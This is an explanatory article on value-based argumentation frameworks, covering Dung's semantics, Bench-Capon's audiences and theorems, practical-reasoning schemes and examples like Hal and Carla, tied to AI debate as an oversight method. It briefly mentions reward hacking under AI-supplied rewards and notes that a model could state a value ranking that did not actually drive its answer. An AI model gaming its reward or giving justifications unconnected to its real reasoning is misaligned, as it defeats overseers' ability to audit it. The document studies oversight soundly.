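# Value-based argumentation in AI debate, justification and auditing

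## The basic ideas of formal argument, values and AI debate

Value-based argumentation is a method for analysing disagreements about what to do. It comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form a computer can process. An analyst writes down the arguments on each side, notes which value each one serves (such as equality or privacy), and works out which arguments a person should accept given their ranking of the values. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, introduced the method in the early 2000s with legal and ethical questions in mind. Users now ask language models such questions every day.

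*Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) describes the stock example, a dispute over the rate of income tax. One side wants to raise the rate to reduce inequality, and the other wants to cut it to encourage enterprise and so raise national output. In the version in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003), the two sides agree on all the facts but still want different rates. Each accepts that the other's policy would have its promised effect and thinks that effect is good.

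### Arguments that later reasons can defeat

An argument, in this field, is a claim with the reasons offered for it. Unlike a mathematical proof, it can lose its force when someone adds information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, use the choice of a holiday, which slightly adapted gives three arguments:

- A: Go to Bali, because it is warm.
- B: Bali is out, because your passport won't arrive in time.
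- C: The passport will arrive in time, because the expedited service takes only two weeks.

Someone who has heard only A should plan for Bali. After hearing B they should drop the plan, and after hearing C they should return to it, although A has not changed.

The standard mathematical treatment is that of Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. An argumentation framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and "attacks" is a relation between them. Dung ignores what the arguments are about and how good their reasons are. All that remains is a diagram of points and arrows, here C → B → A. An extension is a set of arguments that a person can accept together under a stated rule, and the rules rest on a few definitions:

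- A set S is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- An argument is *acceptable* with respect to S if S attacks everything that attacks the argument.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and every member is acceptable with respect to S.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that does not fit inside any larger admissible set.
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest set S for which F(S) = S, where F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S.

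One finds the grounded extension of a finite framework by starting from the empty set and applying F until the set stops growing. In the holiday case, F(∅) = {C}, since C is the only unattacked argument. Next, F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks B, the only attacker of A. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. It is also the only preferred extension. {A} alone is not admissible, since A does not attack B, and {B} is not admissible, since B does not attack C.

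Now suppose the passport office has suspended its expedited service. This fourth argument, D, attacks C, so the result changes to {B, D} and the trip to Bali is ruled out. Bench-Capon (2002), in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, gives the general pattern for such chains, which is that the odd-numbered arguments are accepted and the even-numbered ones rejected, counting from the unattacked end. A finite framework without cycles always has exactly one preferred extension, and finding it takes a number of steps proportional to the number of attacks.

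Dung based his guiding principle on the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". In his example, two speakers whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government does not recognise his. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, and neither speaker can win with them. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. Nothing in the exchange attacks this last argument, so both of the first speaker's arguments are in the grounded extension. Of course, the second speaker could say plenty in reply. An extension depends on which arguments are included, so whoever chooses them has a good deal of power over the result.

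### When two arguments attack each other

The tax dispute has no unattacked argument to settle it. Let R be the argument for raising the rate and L the argument for lowering it. Their recommendations are incompatible, so each attacks the other. Since both are attacked, F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {R} and {L}, because each argument answers its only attacker. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out in *Value-based Argumentation* that the grounded rule lets a person accept neither argument, while the preferred rule allows either but gives no reason to pick one.

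Bench-Capon proved that a finite framework in which no argument attacks itself can have several preferred extensions only if it contains a cycle of even length. R and L attack each other, which makes the shortest such cycle. Dung's exchange about recognition contains a cycle of the same kind, but an argument outside the cycle attacks one of the two arguments in it, so there is only one preferred extension.

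An undecided result is sometimes the right one. Dung gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was a Republican (so presumably not a pacifist) and a Quaker (so presumably a pacifist). Given only those two arguments, a cautious reasoner should draw no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist until they learn more about him. More information would not help in the tax dispute, because the two sides already agree about what each policy would do.

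One repair is to accept a factual claim only if it appears in every preferred extension, but to accept a proposal for action if it appears in at least one. Bench-Capon and Atkinson grant that this captures the existence of a choice, but they object that it neither gives a reason for the choice nor helps anyone predict future choices from past ones.

### Audiences and direction of fit

They drew on two philosophers. Chaïm Perelman, whose background was in jurisprudence, held that the force of an argument depends partly on the audience it addresses. When people oppose each other over a decision, he wrote, "it is not because they commit some error of logic or calculation", but because they differ over which rule applies, which ends matter and how to read the facts. This is clearest in court, where both parties may make sound arguments that rest on different values, and the judge has to prefer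 one. The judge must then defend that preference to the parties, other judges and the public, which is why Bench-Capon wants it to be rational, "or at least capable of rationalization". Expertise does not guarantee that judges will agree. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson illustrate the role of the audience with the British tax cuts of the 1980s. At Conservative Party conferences, full of high earners, it was enough to argue that people deserved to keep more of what they earned. Most voters did not pay the higher rates, so the government needed to give them another argument, that the benefits would "trickle down" to everyone. The example is a little awkward for the theory because the trickle-down argument rests on a prediction about the economy, which could be false however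 much an audience likes it. An argument can therefore persuade an audience without giving it a good reason, though Bench-Capon and Atkinson do insist that an argument must be sound and have plausible premises before an audience's values are considered.

John Searle's idea of direction of fit explains why values may properly settle some questions and not others. A belief is supposed to fit the world. There is one actual world, so a question of fact has a right answer, and letting one's wishes influence that answer is wishful thinking. A person acts, by contrast, to make the world fit what they want. Many futures are possible, and people want different ones, so Searle concluded that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree about what to do. People disagree about facts too, but complete information ought to end those disputes.

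In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's example, Trevor wants to fly to a conference in Paris because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can deny the other's reason. If they take the train, they will do so *even though* the plane is quicker. But a train strike would rule out the train however much they value comfort.

A moral realist might object that there is a fact about whether equality matters more than enterprise, so one party to the tax dispute is mistaken. The method is compatible with this view, because it requires only that the parties have not settled the question and that neither can prove the answer to the other. A more practical worry is that real disputes mix disagreement about values with disagreement about a policy's effects, since people who dislike a policy also tend to doubt its promised benefits.

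### AI debate

Debate, in AI safety, is a proposal for supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set it out as a game:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, on an instruction such as to reward the most useful true statement.
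5. The winner's gain is the loser's loss, and training pushes each system to win more often.

The judge can be much weaker than the debaters. Training by self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself, uses the judge's verdicts as the reward, and a second model can learn to predict those verdicts when human time is short. After training, a user can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the winning strategy.

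The exchange about Bali shows why a short debate might be enough. A full case for a destination would cover beaches, weather, cost and much else, with objections to every point. The debaters instead follow a single line of argument, and each picks the point most damaging to the other. The debate ends when one of them has no reply left that would change the judge's mind. If both debaters are strong, the result is evidence about how the full argument would have ended.

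Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. With one statement x from one system, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?", which make up the class NP. When an opponent can reply with y, the question becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1?", which is harder. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

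The algorithm H always returns the right bit, but a human judge choosing a holiday has to rank the options. The original example depends on that ranking, since a two-round debate finds the best destination if the judge can rank any pair. The ranking is a value ordering that exists only in the judge's head. This hardly matters for holidays, but the tax dispute is about the ranking itself. Irving and colleagues do allow a debater to argue that a question has no confident answer, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. That outcome is much like the empty grounded extension, and neither is much help to a finance minister who has to set a rate.

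### The missing right answer

To test whether debate works, researchers need to know when the judge was right. Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which two systems saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. Every image had a label, so the researchers could assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie, and count how often the judge was right. They doubted that success on images would carry over to complex moral questions, and called for experiments with human judges on value judgements.

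Most later work has kept to questions with labelled answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, explain that politically polarised topics often have no objective answer against which to score a judge. Even claims described as "controversial" tend to be ones that can be checked. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited judges with opposing views of COVID-19, but the 121 claims under debate came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate training also uses questions with checkable answers. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where an AI model supplies the reward, the judge is instructed to assess whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

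In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They could not compute accuracy, so they measured how often each debater won. Models won more often when they defended the side they had favoured beforehand, yet a separate AI judge rated their arguments for the other side as better. Winning is therefore a poor measure of how well a model argues. A change in the judge's opinion is no better a measure, since the change might be for the worse.

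*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research assistant is safe. It excludes questions that involve value judgements. For the remaining questions, the researchers can compare human judgement with the truth only in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. In other fields, they propose checking whether human judgement looks roughly reasonable and whether it shows known biases.

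Answers can be evaluated without an answer key. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes accepting an answer if no adversary, within a fixed budget, can produce a specific error that a checker then confirms. This test would catch a false claim about what a tax cut costs, but not a preference for enterprise over equality, because the preference contains no error to point out.

Value-based argumentation lets anyone check whether a conclusion follows from an audience's stated ranking of values. An attack on an argument fails if the audience ranks the value behind that argument above the value behind the attack. This might help with AI in three ways. A model could show the tradeoff between values in its justification, meaning the reasons it gives the reader for an answer, as distinct from any reasoning it wrote before answering. A debate judge could rule on a contested question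 using a stated ranking rather than their own. An auditor could try to find out which values determined an answer. Auditing looks the hardest, because a model can state a ranking that had no influence on its answer.

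## How a ranking of values settles a conflict between arguments

To Dung's arguments and attacks, Bench-Capon adds a set of values, a label for the value each argument serves, and a set of audiences. A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) is a tuple (AR, attacks, V, val, P):

- AR is a finite set of arguments.
- "attacks" is a relation on AR in which no argument attacks itself.
- V is a non-empty set of values.
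- val is a function that gives each argument one value, which accepting the argument would promote or protect.
- P is a set of audiences, each with its own ordering of V.

The analyst has to label each argument with a value, and allowing only one value per argument is a simplification. Argument A *defeats* argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer val(B) to val(A). An attacking argument therefore also defeats its target when the two share a value or the audience has not ranked their values against each other.

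To find what an audience should accept, one deletes the attacks that fail under its ranking of values and treats what is left as an ordinary Dung framework. In the tax dispute, R (raise the rate) promotes equality and L (lower it) promotes enterprise. If an audience ranks equality first, L's attack on R fails and R's attack on L succeeds, so the only preferred extension is {R}. If it ranks enterprise first, the only preferred extension is {L}.

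A ranking also commits its holder to other verdicts. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, point out that someone who sets aside one enterprise-based objection because equality matters more must set aside every such objection to an equality-based argument. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, randomly marked each attack in small networks of arguments as succeeding or failing, then checked whether any assignment of values and strict ranking could produce that pattern. This was possible for 54.9% of the patterns with three arguments, 20.3% with four and 4.1% with five. Real disputes are not random, but the figures suggest that a ranking could not explain every possible set of verdicts.

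### Accepting an argument despite an objection

An argument remains after its failed attack is deleted. Suppose an objector says only that a higher tax rate would discourage enterprise, without proposing a cut. This objection, O, attacks R. R does not attack O, because wanting equality is no reason to doubt that a higher rate would discourage enterprise. An audience that ranks equality first will accept both. O is then overridden, meaning that its attack fails but no argument defeats it. L is a rival proposal, so it and R attack each other, and for this audience R defeats L. Whether an argument ends up overridden or defeated can therefore depend on whether the analyst drew the attack in one direction or both.

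Many logicians consider joint acceptance a defect. As Sadowski and Chudziak note in *Choosing the Lens* (2026), an extension can contain both an argument and its attacker, and if their conclusions contradict each other, the accepted set is inconsistent. One standard repair reverses a failed attack, so that R would defeat O. Another keeps the failed attack as a bar to accepting both arguments. Either repair is sensible when the conclusions are incompatible. But O describes a drawback that the audience has accepted, and reversing its attack would record O as defeated. Simply deleting the failed attack leaves both arguments accepted, which gives a better record for anyone who wants to see the tradeoff.

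Bench-Capon and colleagues keep overridden arguments in the extension and read the result as "even though y, I will accept x". They add that people should act only on *effective* arguments, which are accepted arguments whose attacks all succeed.

### One answer for each audience

Bench-Capon's central theorem is that if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it is not empty. The proof assumes a complete ranking of the values and at least one argument.

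1. Delete the failed attacks, and suppose that a cycle remains: A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ → A₁.
2. Every attack in this cycle succeeds, so the audience never prefers the target's value to the attacker's. Following the arrows, the value either stays the same or drops in the ranking.
3. The cycle returns to A₁, so the value cannot have dropped anywhere. All the arguments in the cycle then share one value, which contradicts the assumption. No cycle remains.
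4. A finite framework without cycles has an unattacked argument. Otherwise one could walk backwards from attacker to attacker for ever, and such a walk would have to revisit an argument, which would make a cycle.
5. Every preferred extension contains every unattacked argument. Adding one to an admissible set cannot cause a conflict, because if it attacked a member, the set would have to attack it back, and nothing attacks it.
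6. Accept these arguments, reject everything they defeat, and remove both groups. What is left still has no cycles, so the same reasoning applies until no arguments remain.

The steps involve no choices, so there is only one possible result, and Step 4 guarantees that it is not empty. The steps also serve as an algorithm, which Bench-Capon calls EXTEND. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that the result is also the grounded extension, so a cautious reasoner and a permissive one accept the same arguments.

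The ranking must be complete. If an audience has no preference between equality and enterprise, both attacks in the tax dispute succeed and {R} and {L} are both preferred extensions, leaving the audience with its original dilemma. Bench-Capon's 2003 definition of an audience allows partial rankings like this one, for which his theorem is false. The 2007 paper restricts audiences to total orderings.

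Cycles of attacks among arguments that share a value are easy to find because, as Bench-Capon explains, one can separate the arguments by value and search each group. He regards such a cycle as a sign of faulty reasoning, since an odd cycle resembles a paradox and an even one is a dilemma that somebody should have resolved beforehand. This conclusion seems hasty. If two patients need the only ventilator, the argument for treating each one rests on the value of life and attacks the argument for treating the other, but the analyst has made no mistake. Ranking life against other values cannot settle that conflict.

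### Arguments that every audience accepts

An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it is in the preferred extension under every ordering of the values, *subjectively acceptable* if it is in under at least one, and *indefensible* if it is in under none. (The 2007 paper reserves "subjectively acceptable" for arguments that some orderings accept and others reject.)

An argument that nothing attacks is objectively acceptable, but so are some arguments that do have attackers. One example is X in the cycle X → Y → Z → X, where X has the value privacy and Y and Z have the value security.

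- *Privacy first.* Z's attack on X fails. X defeats Y, and Y was Z's only attacker. The extension is {X, Z}, with Z overridden.
- *Security first.* X's attack on Y fails. Y defeats Z, and Z was X's only attacker. The extension is {X, Y}, with X overridden.

Both audiences accept X, one because privacy outweighs the objection and the other because Y defeats the objection. In Dung's system, the only admissible set in this cycle is the empty one. Bench-Capon presented the two audiences' agreement on X as his key result because it means people can agree on an argument while disagreeing about values.

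"Objectively" is a strong word, though, because the status holds only for the arguments and attacks being considered. It also depends on arguments sharing values. If every argument had its own value, an audience could reject any attacked argument by ranking the attacker's value first.

Ranking values can also remove an argument's support. Suppose a proposal faces one objection based on privacy and another based on security. A security-based argument answers the privacy objection, and a privacy-based argument answers the security objection. Without values, both answers succeed and the proposal stands. If privacy ranks first, the answer to the privacy objection fails, and that objection defeats the proposal. If security ranks first, the security objection defeats it in the same way. The proposal is therefore indefensible under either ranking, even though nobody has refuted the answer to either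 objection.

### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example comes from the legal theorists Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before collapsing into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he lets himself in and uses some of her insulin. Was he justified, and does he owe her compensation? The discussion starts with four arguments:

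- A (life): Hal was justified, because people may use the property of others to save their own lives.
- B (property): It is wrong to infringe someone's property rights. B attacks A.
- C (property): If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.
- D (life): Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of poverty, so he has no duty to pay even if he can. D attacks C.

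Coleman's position uses the first three arguments. C and B share a value, so C defeats B under either ranking, and A stands. Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

Christie adds D. If life ranks first, D defeats C, which leaves B undefeated, but B's attack on A fails. The extension is {A, B, D}. B is overridden, so Carla's property claim is still good but matters less than Hal's life. If property ranks first, D's attack on C fails and C defeats B. The extension is then {A, C, D}, and D is overridden. Hal was justified under either ranking, and the ranking determines only whether he has to pay.

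Without values, D would lead to A's defeat, because A would be the fourth argument in a chain. With values, that would require life to outrank property when D attacks C, and property to outrank life when B attacks A. No ranking allows both. More generally, when tracing a single line of attacks back from an argument, one can stop as soon as a value reappears after a different one.

How could someone who ranks life first still insist on compensation? Bench-Capon tries two replies:

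- E (property): Poverty is no defence to theft, since we prosecute starving people who steal food. E attacks D, and A attacks E.
- F (life): Hal is endangering Carla's life. F attacks A, and C attacks F, because Carla is not in danger if Hal compensates her properly.

Adding E does not change the result. An audience that ranks life first ignores E's attack on D, and one that ranks property first already accepts C without E. Adding F does change the result, as the table shows. The table's last two rows also include another argument, G, that Carla has plenty of insulin.

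| Arguments | Ranked first | Accepted | Defeated | Overridden (among those accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | life | A, B, D | C | B |
| A to D | property | A, C, D | B | D |
| A to F | life | B, D, E, F | A, C | B, E |
| A to F | property | A, C, E | B, D, F | A |
| A to G | life | A, B, D, G | C, E, F | B |
| A to G | property | A, C, E, G | B, D, F | A |

Once F is included, an audience that ranks life first rejects the argument for saving Hal's life, while one that ranks property first accepts it. This makes some sense, because the first audience has dropped the duty to compensate, which kept Carla safe. But the result also reflects a crude label. "Life" covers both Hal's life and Carla's, so ranking it above property cannot settle a conflict between their lives.

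The same rows show a problem with the rule about effective arguments. When property ranks first, A's attack on E fails, so A is not effective and Hal should apparently not act on it. But E concerns only whether poverty excuses theft, and Hal's payment has already compensated for the theft.

Bench-Capon and colleagues later reworked the case with twelve arguments and separate values for each person's life and each person's wealth. They then worked out which preferences each theorist needs if Hal has no money. Coleman, who would have Hal leave the insulin, must rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. Christie, who would let him take it, must rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men differ over whose interests to favour. But anyone who ranks both lives above both people's wealth holds both preferences. The positions constructed for the two men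 also differ on whether Carla can afford to replace the insulin. Coleman's includes the claim that she can't, and Christie's includes the claim that she can.

The verdict also depends heavily on how the analyst draws the graph. In his first paper on the method, from 2002, Bench-Capon also gave Hal's case six arguments and the values life and property. But where the later version has B and C, he used a single property argument, that Hal is justified only if he compensates Carla. He also added a life-based objection to Christie, that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's. No audience accepts A in that graph, whereas the audience that ranks property first accepts it in the later one. Once the graph exists, anyone can check what follows from a ranking, but the ranking doesn't help them judge whether the graph is fair.

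### Why every audience ranks fact first

Argument G, that Carla has plenty of insulin, attacks F. G states a fact, but the framework requires it to have a value. If that value could rank below life, an audience that put life first could ignore G and still believe that Carla was in danger. Bench-Capon therefore treats fact as a value that every audience ranks above all others. G then always defeats F, and A is accepted under both of the remaining orderings. This builds Searle's direction of fit into the formal system.

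The device assumes that everyone agrees on which arguments are factual. A factual argument defeats any value-based argument it attacks, and only another factual argument can defeat it. In the tax dispute, an analyst who classed "lower rates will raise national output" as factual would therefore be protecting a contested forecast from defeat by any value-based argument. The device also has no degrees, so "Carla probably has enough" must either count as a fact or not, even though Hal's decision might well depend on how probable it is.

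A ranking of values also works best when the facts are settled. Suppose someone replies with H, that Carla does not have ample insulin. G and H attack each other and share a value, so they form the kind of cycle that the theorem excludes, and each ranking now has two preferred extensions. With life ahead of property they are {A, B, D, G} and {B, D, E, F, H}. With property ahead of life they are {A, C, E, G} and {A, C, E, H}. A is missing from only one of the four, when life ranks first and insulin is short. Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded assume whichever fact suits them, so a determined opponent can keep rejecting A by relying on that one case. Bench-Capon recommends resolving factual disputes before turning to values.

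### The cost of checking every ranking

Evaluating the arguments for one audience takes a number of steps proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of attacks, provided the audience ranks all the values and there are no cycles within a single value. The obvious way to find out whether an argument is objectively acceptable is to repeat this for every ordering of the values. There are k! orderings of k values, which is 2 for two values, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, call this method impractical for ten values. That looks pessimistic for small disputes, since a computer can evaluate a graph with a hundred attacks in microseconds. Trying every ordering is infeasible for twenty values, which have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

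Deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable, meaning accepted under at least one ranking of the values, is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. A ranking under which the argument is accepted is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. Deciding objective acceptance, which requires the argument to be accepted under every ranking, is coNP-complete. One ranking under which the argument is rejected is enough to disprove objective acceptance, and it is quick to check but may be hard to find.

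The proof by Bench-Capon and colleagues translates a standard logic problem into arguments. The problem is to decide whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is true.

1. For each variable, build a ring of four arguments whose values alternate between "x is true" and "x is false". By ranking one of these values above the other, an audience picks a truth value for x.
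2. Turn each clause into an argument that attacks a target argument and shares its value.
3. For each variable in a clause, let one argument from its ring attack the clause. That attack can defeat the clause only if the audience has picked the truth value that satisfies it.

Some audience accepts the target if and only if some choice satisfies the whole formula, because the target survives only when every clause argument is defeated. The proof for objective acceptance adds one more argument, which has the same value as the target and which only the target attacks. Every audience accepts this added argument exactly when no choice satisfies the formula.

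Some kinds of graph are easier to evaluate. Tree-shaped disputes are always easy in Dung's system, but they can be hard once values are added, because two arguments far apart in the tree may share a value and so depend on the same preference. Kim and colleagues therefore use an extended graph, which also joins any two arguments that share a value. Their results, and earlier ones by Paul Dunne that they report, are as follows.

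| Restriction on the framework | Deciding subjective or objective acceptance |
|---|---|
| Each argument has its own value | Trivial |
| At most two arguments share a value | Still hard, even with only one attack between arguments of the same value |
| At most two arguments share a value, and they form two camps with no attacks inside either camp | Polynomial time |
| The attacks form a tree, and up to three arguments share a value | Still hard |
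| The extended graph is close to being a tree (bounded treewidth) | Linear time |

The result in the last row suits disputes with many values and only a few arguments for each. The extended graph joins all arguments that share a value to one another, so a value with many arguments makes the graph much less like a tree. Bench-Capon expects disputes in practice to have a few values with many arguments each, in which case it is enough to try every ordering of the values.

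Inferring a ranking from verdicts can be easier than either problem. Given the complete set of arguments that somebody accepts, Bench-Capon and colleagues show how to find, in polynomial time, a ranking that would produce exactly that set, if one exists. Any attack between two accepted arguments must have failed, so the person must prefer the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. Every rejected argument must have an accepted attacker whose attack succeeded. The method needs the complete set. If we know only that the person accepts a particular argument, finding a ranking that would explain it is the NP-complete problem again.

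## How an argument for an action is built and questioned

Before a value-based argumentation framework can be evaluated, someone has to write the arguments, assign each one a value and decide which arguments attack which. Bench-Capon did this by hand for Hal and Carla, and small changes to his graph changed the verdict. Argumentation schemes make this work more systematic. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with blanks to fill in, along with a list of critical questions, each about one way the argument can fail.

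*The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) gives the example of arguing from someone's position to know. If Professor Hayes is in a position to know whether eggs are rich in cholesterol, and he says they are, that is a reason to believe it. But a listener can ask whether Hayes is in a position to know, and if he turns out not to be a nutritionist, the argument no longer supports the claim.

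The philosopher Douglas Walton did most to develop schemes of this kind. His 1996 book contains about thirty, according to *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998). On his account, true premises create a presumption in favour of the conclusion, so a listener may accept it for now. Asking a critical question suspends the presumption until somebody answers it satisfactorily.

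### Walton's schemes for deciding what to do

Two of Walton's schemes are about action. In the sufficient condition scheme, an agent has a goal G, doing A is enough to achieve G, and so the agent ought to do A. The necessary condition scheme is the same except that A is the only way to achieve G. Both have four critical questions:

1. Is there another way to achieve G?
2. Can the agent do A?
3. Does the agent have other goals that matter here?
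4. Does A have other consequences that matter here?

These questions are sensible, but they don't help anyone weigh the answers. Suppose a minister wants fewer road deaths, and both speed cameras and driver education would achieve this. Each policy fits the sufficient condition scheme, and each is an answer to question 1 about the other. In answer to question 4, cameras intrude on privacy and education costs more. Neither scheme helps the minister decide which drawback is worse, because both record her goal but not why she has it.

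The word "goal" is also ambiguous. *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) gives the example of a man in Liverpool who takes the 1.30 train to London, where a friend is about to leave for Australia. He could say that he wants to be in London by 4.30, that he wants to see his friend, or that friendship requires him to say goodbye. The alternatives to the train depend on which of these he means. If he wants to be in London, he could drive. If he wants to see his friend, they could meet at Heathrow without his going into London. If he is acting out of friendship, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

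### Five parts and seventeen questions

Atkinson and colleagues therefore split Walton's goal into three parts, namely the new state of affairs, the features of it that the agent wants, and the value that makes those features worth wanting. With the circumstances and the action, this gives a five-part scheme:

- The circumstances are R.
- Doing A in R would lead to new circumstances S.
- S includes the goal G.
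- Achieving G promotes the value V.
- So we should do A.

In a negative version, the reason not to do A is that it would lead to something that demotes V. Splitting up the goal also raises the number of questions from Walton's four to sixteen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later added a seventeenth because the result of an action can depend on what other people do. The table keeps their numbering.

| Kind of question | No. | Question |
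|---|---|---|
| Fact | 1 | Are the circumstances as described? |
| | 12 | Could such circumstances exist? |
| | 13 | Can the agent do the action? |
| Consequence | 2 | Would the action lead to the stated circumstances? |
| | 3 | Would those circumstances include the goal? |
| | 14 | Could those new circumstances exist? |
| | 15 | Can anyone achieve the goal? |
| | 17 | Might other people act in a way that leads somewhere else? |
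| Alternatives | 5 | Could another action lead to the same circumstances? |
| | 6 | Could another action achieve the same goal? |
| | 7 | Could another action promote the same value? |
| | 11 | Would the action rule out another one that promotes a different value? |
| Value | 4 | Does the goal promote the stated value? |
| | 8 | Is there a side effect that demotes this value? |
| | 9 | Is there a side effect that demotes a different value? |
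| | 10 | Does the action also promote a different value? |
| | 16 | Is this a legitimate value? |

Question 10 is unusual because answering yes gives another reason for the action, not an objection to it. People with different values may therefore be able to agree on what to do without agreeing on why.

Question 16 raises an objection that a value ordering cannot express. Someone who thinks obeying the speed limit has no worth in itself can rank "compliance" last, but they would still have to accept a compliance-based argument that nothing attacks. To reject the value altogether, they have to remove it from the framework.

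The kinds of question also overlap. Atkinson and colleagues class question 4, whether a goal promotes a value, as a dispute about what is true, although it sounds like a matter of values. They class question 16 as a dispute about how to represent the problem. Anyone who wants to settle the facts before turning to preferences may therefore face disagreement about which questions are factual.

### Generating the questions from a model

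To let a computer find arguments and objections, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe the situation as a set of states with transitions between them. Their model, an action-based alternating transition system with values, has these main parts:

- Q is a set of states, including a starting state q₀. Each state says which propositions on a fixed list are true.
- Each agent has its own set of actions. A *joint action* j consists of one action by each agent, all at the same time.
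- τ(q, j) is the state that results from joint action j in state q. It is undefined if j is impossible there.
- V is a set of values. δ(q, q′, v) is +, − or =, depending on whether moving from q to q′ promotes value v, demotes it or leaves it alone.

A program can then find an argument for action A by searching for a joint action j that includes A and leads from q₀ to a state q′ where the goal has been achieved and δ(q₀, q′, v) = + for some value v. It can also check many of the critical questions by searching. For question 9, it looks for another value w with δ(q₀, q′, w) = −. For question 7, it looks for a different joint action that also promotes v. For question 17, it keeps A fixed and looks for other agents' actions that would lead to a different state. In *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon implemented this approach as a Prolog program.

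Labelling pairs of states is not always enough. Trevor and Katie start in Liverpool and end in Paris whether they fly or take the train, so δ has to give both journeys the same labels. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues add a second function, ε(j, v), in *Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation*. This function labels the joint action itself, so taking the train can promote comfort and flying can promote speed.

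A program can usefully answer only eight of the seventeen questions (5 to 11 and 17) by searching the model. The other nine are about whether the model is right. Any argument the program generates from the model will pass these nine automatically, because the model already contains the circumstances, consequences and values used in the argument, so only someone with a different view of the world can raise them.

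### The speed-camera example

*Semantic Models for Policy Deliberation* applies the method to road deaths in the UK, using imagined responses to a government consultation. A road safety group proposes speed cameras. The proposal implicitly assumes that cameras make motorists slow down and that slower driving reduces fatal accidents. Critics deny the second assumption, so the model adds an agent called Nature, whose "action" determines whether deaths fall. Supporters of cameras reply that obeying the law is good in itself, which adds compliance to the values in the model. Other responses concern the budget, driver education as an alternative, and the effect of cameras on privacy.

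The finished model has three propositions, all true at the start: there are too many road deaths, many motorists speed, and privacy is respected. The Government has three possible actions, while motorists and Nature have two each. This would make twelve joint actions, but the model keeps six.

| Government | Motorists | Road deaths | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | keep speeding | stay too high | none | none |
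| installs cameras | keep speeding | stay too high | budget | freedom |
| installs cameras | slow down | stay too high | compliance | freedom |
| installs cameras | slow down | fall | life, compliance | freedom |
| educates drivers | keep speeding | fall | life | budget |
| educates drivers | slow down | fall | life, compliance | budget |

Cameras help the budget if motorists keep speeding, because the fines bring in more than expected. The model assumes that education always reduces deaths because better drivers can cope with higher speeds. This assumption is generous, and it rules out most factual objections to the argument for education.

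Each + in the table gives a reason to act and each − gives a reason not to:

- C1 (life): Install cameras, to save lives.
- C2 (compliance): Install cameras, so that more people obey the law.
- C3 (budget): Install cameras, for the fines.
- E1 (life): Educate drivers, to save lives.
- E2 (compliance): Educate drivers, so that more people obey the law.
- N1 (freedom): Don't install cameras, because they intrude on privacy.
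- N2 (budget): Don't educate drivers, because it costs too much.

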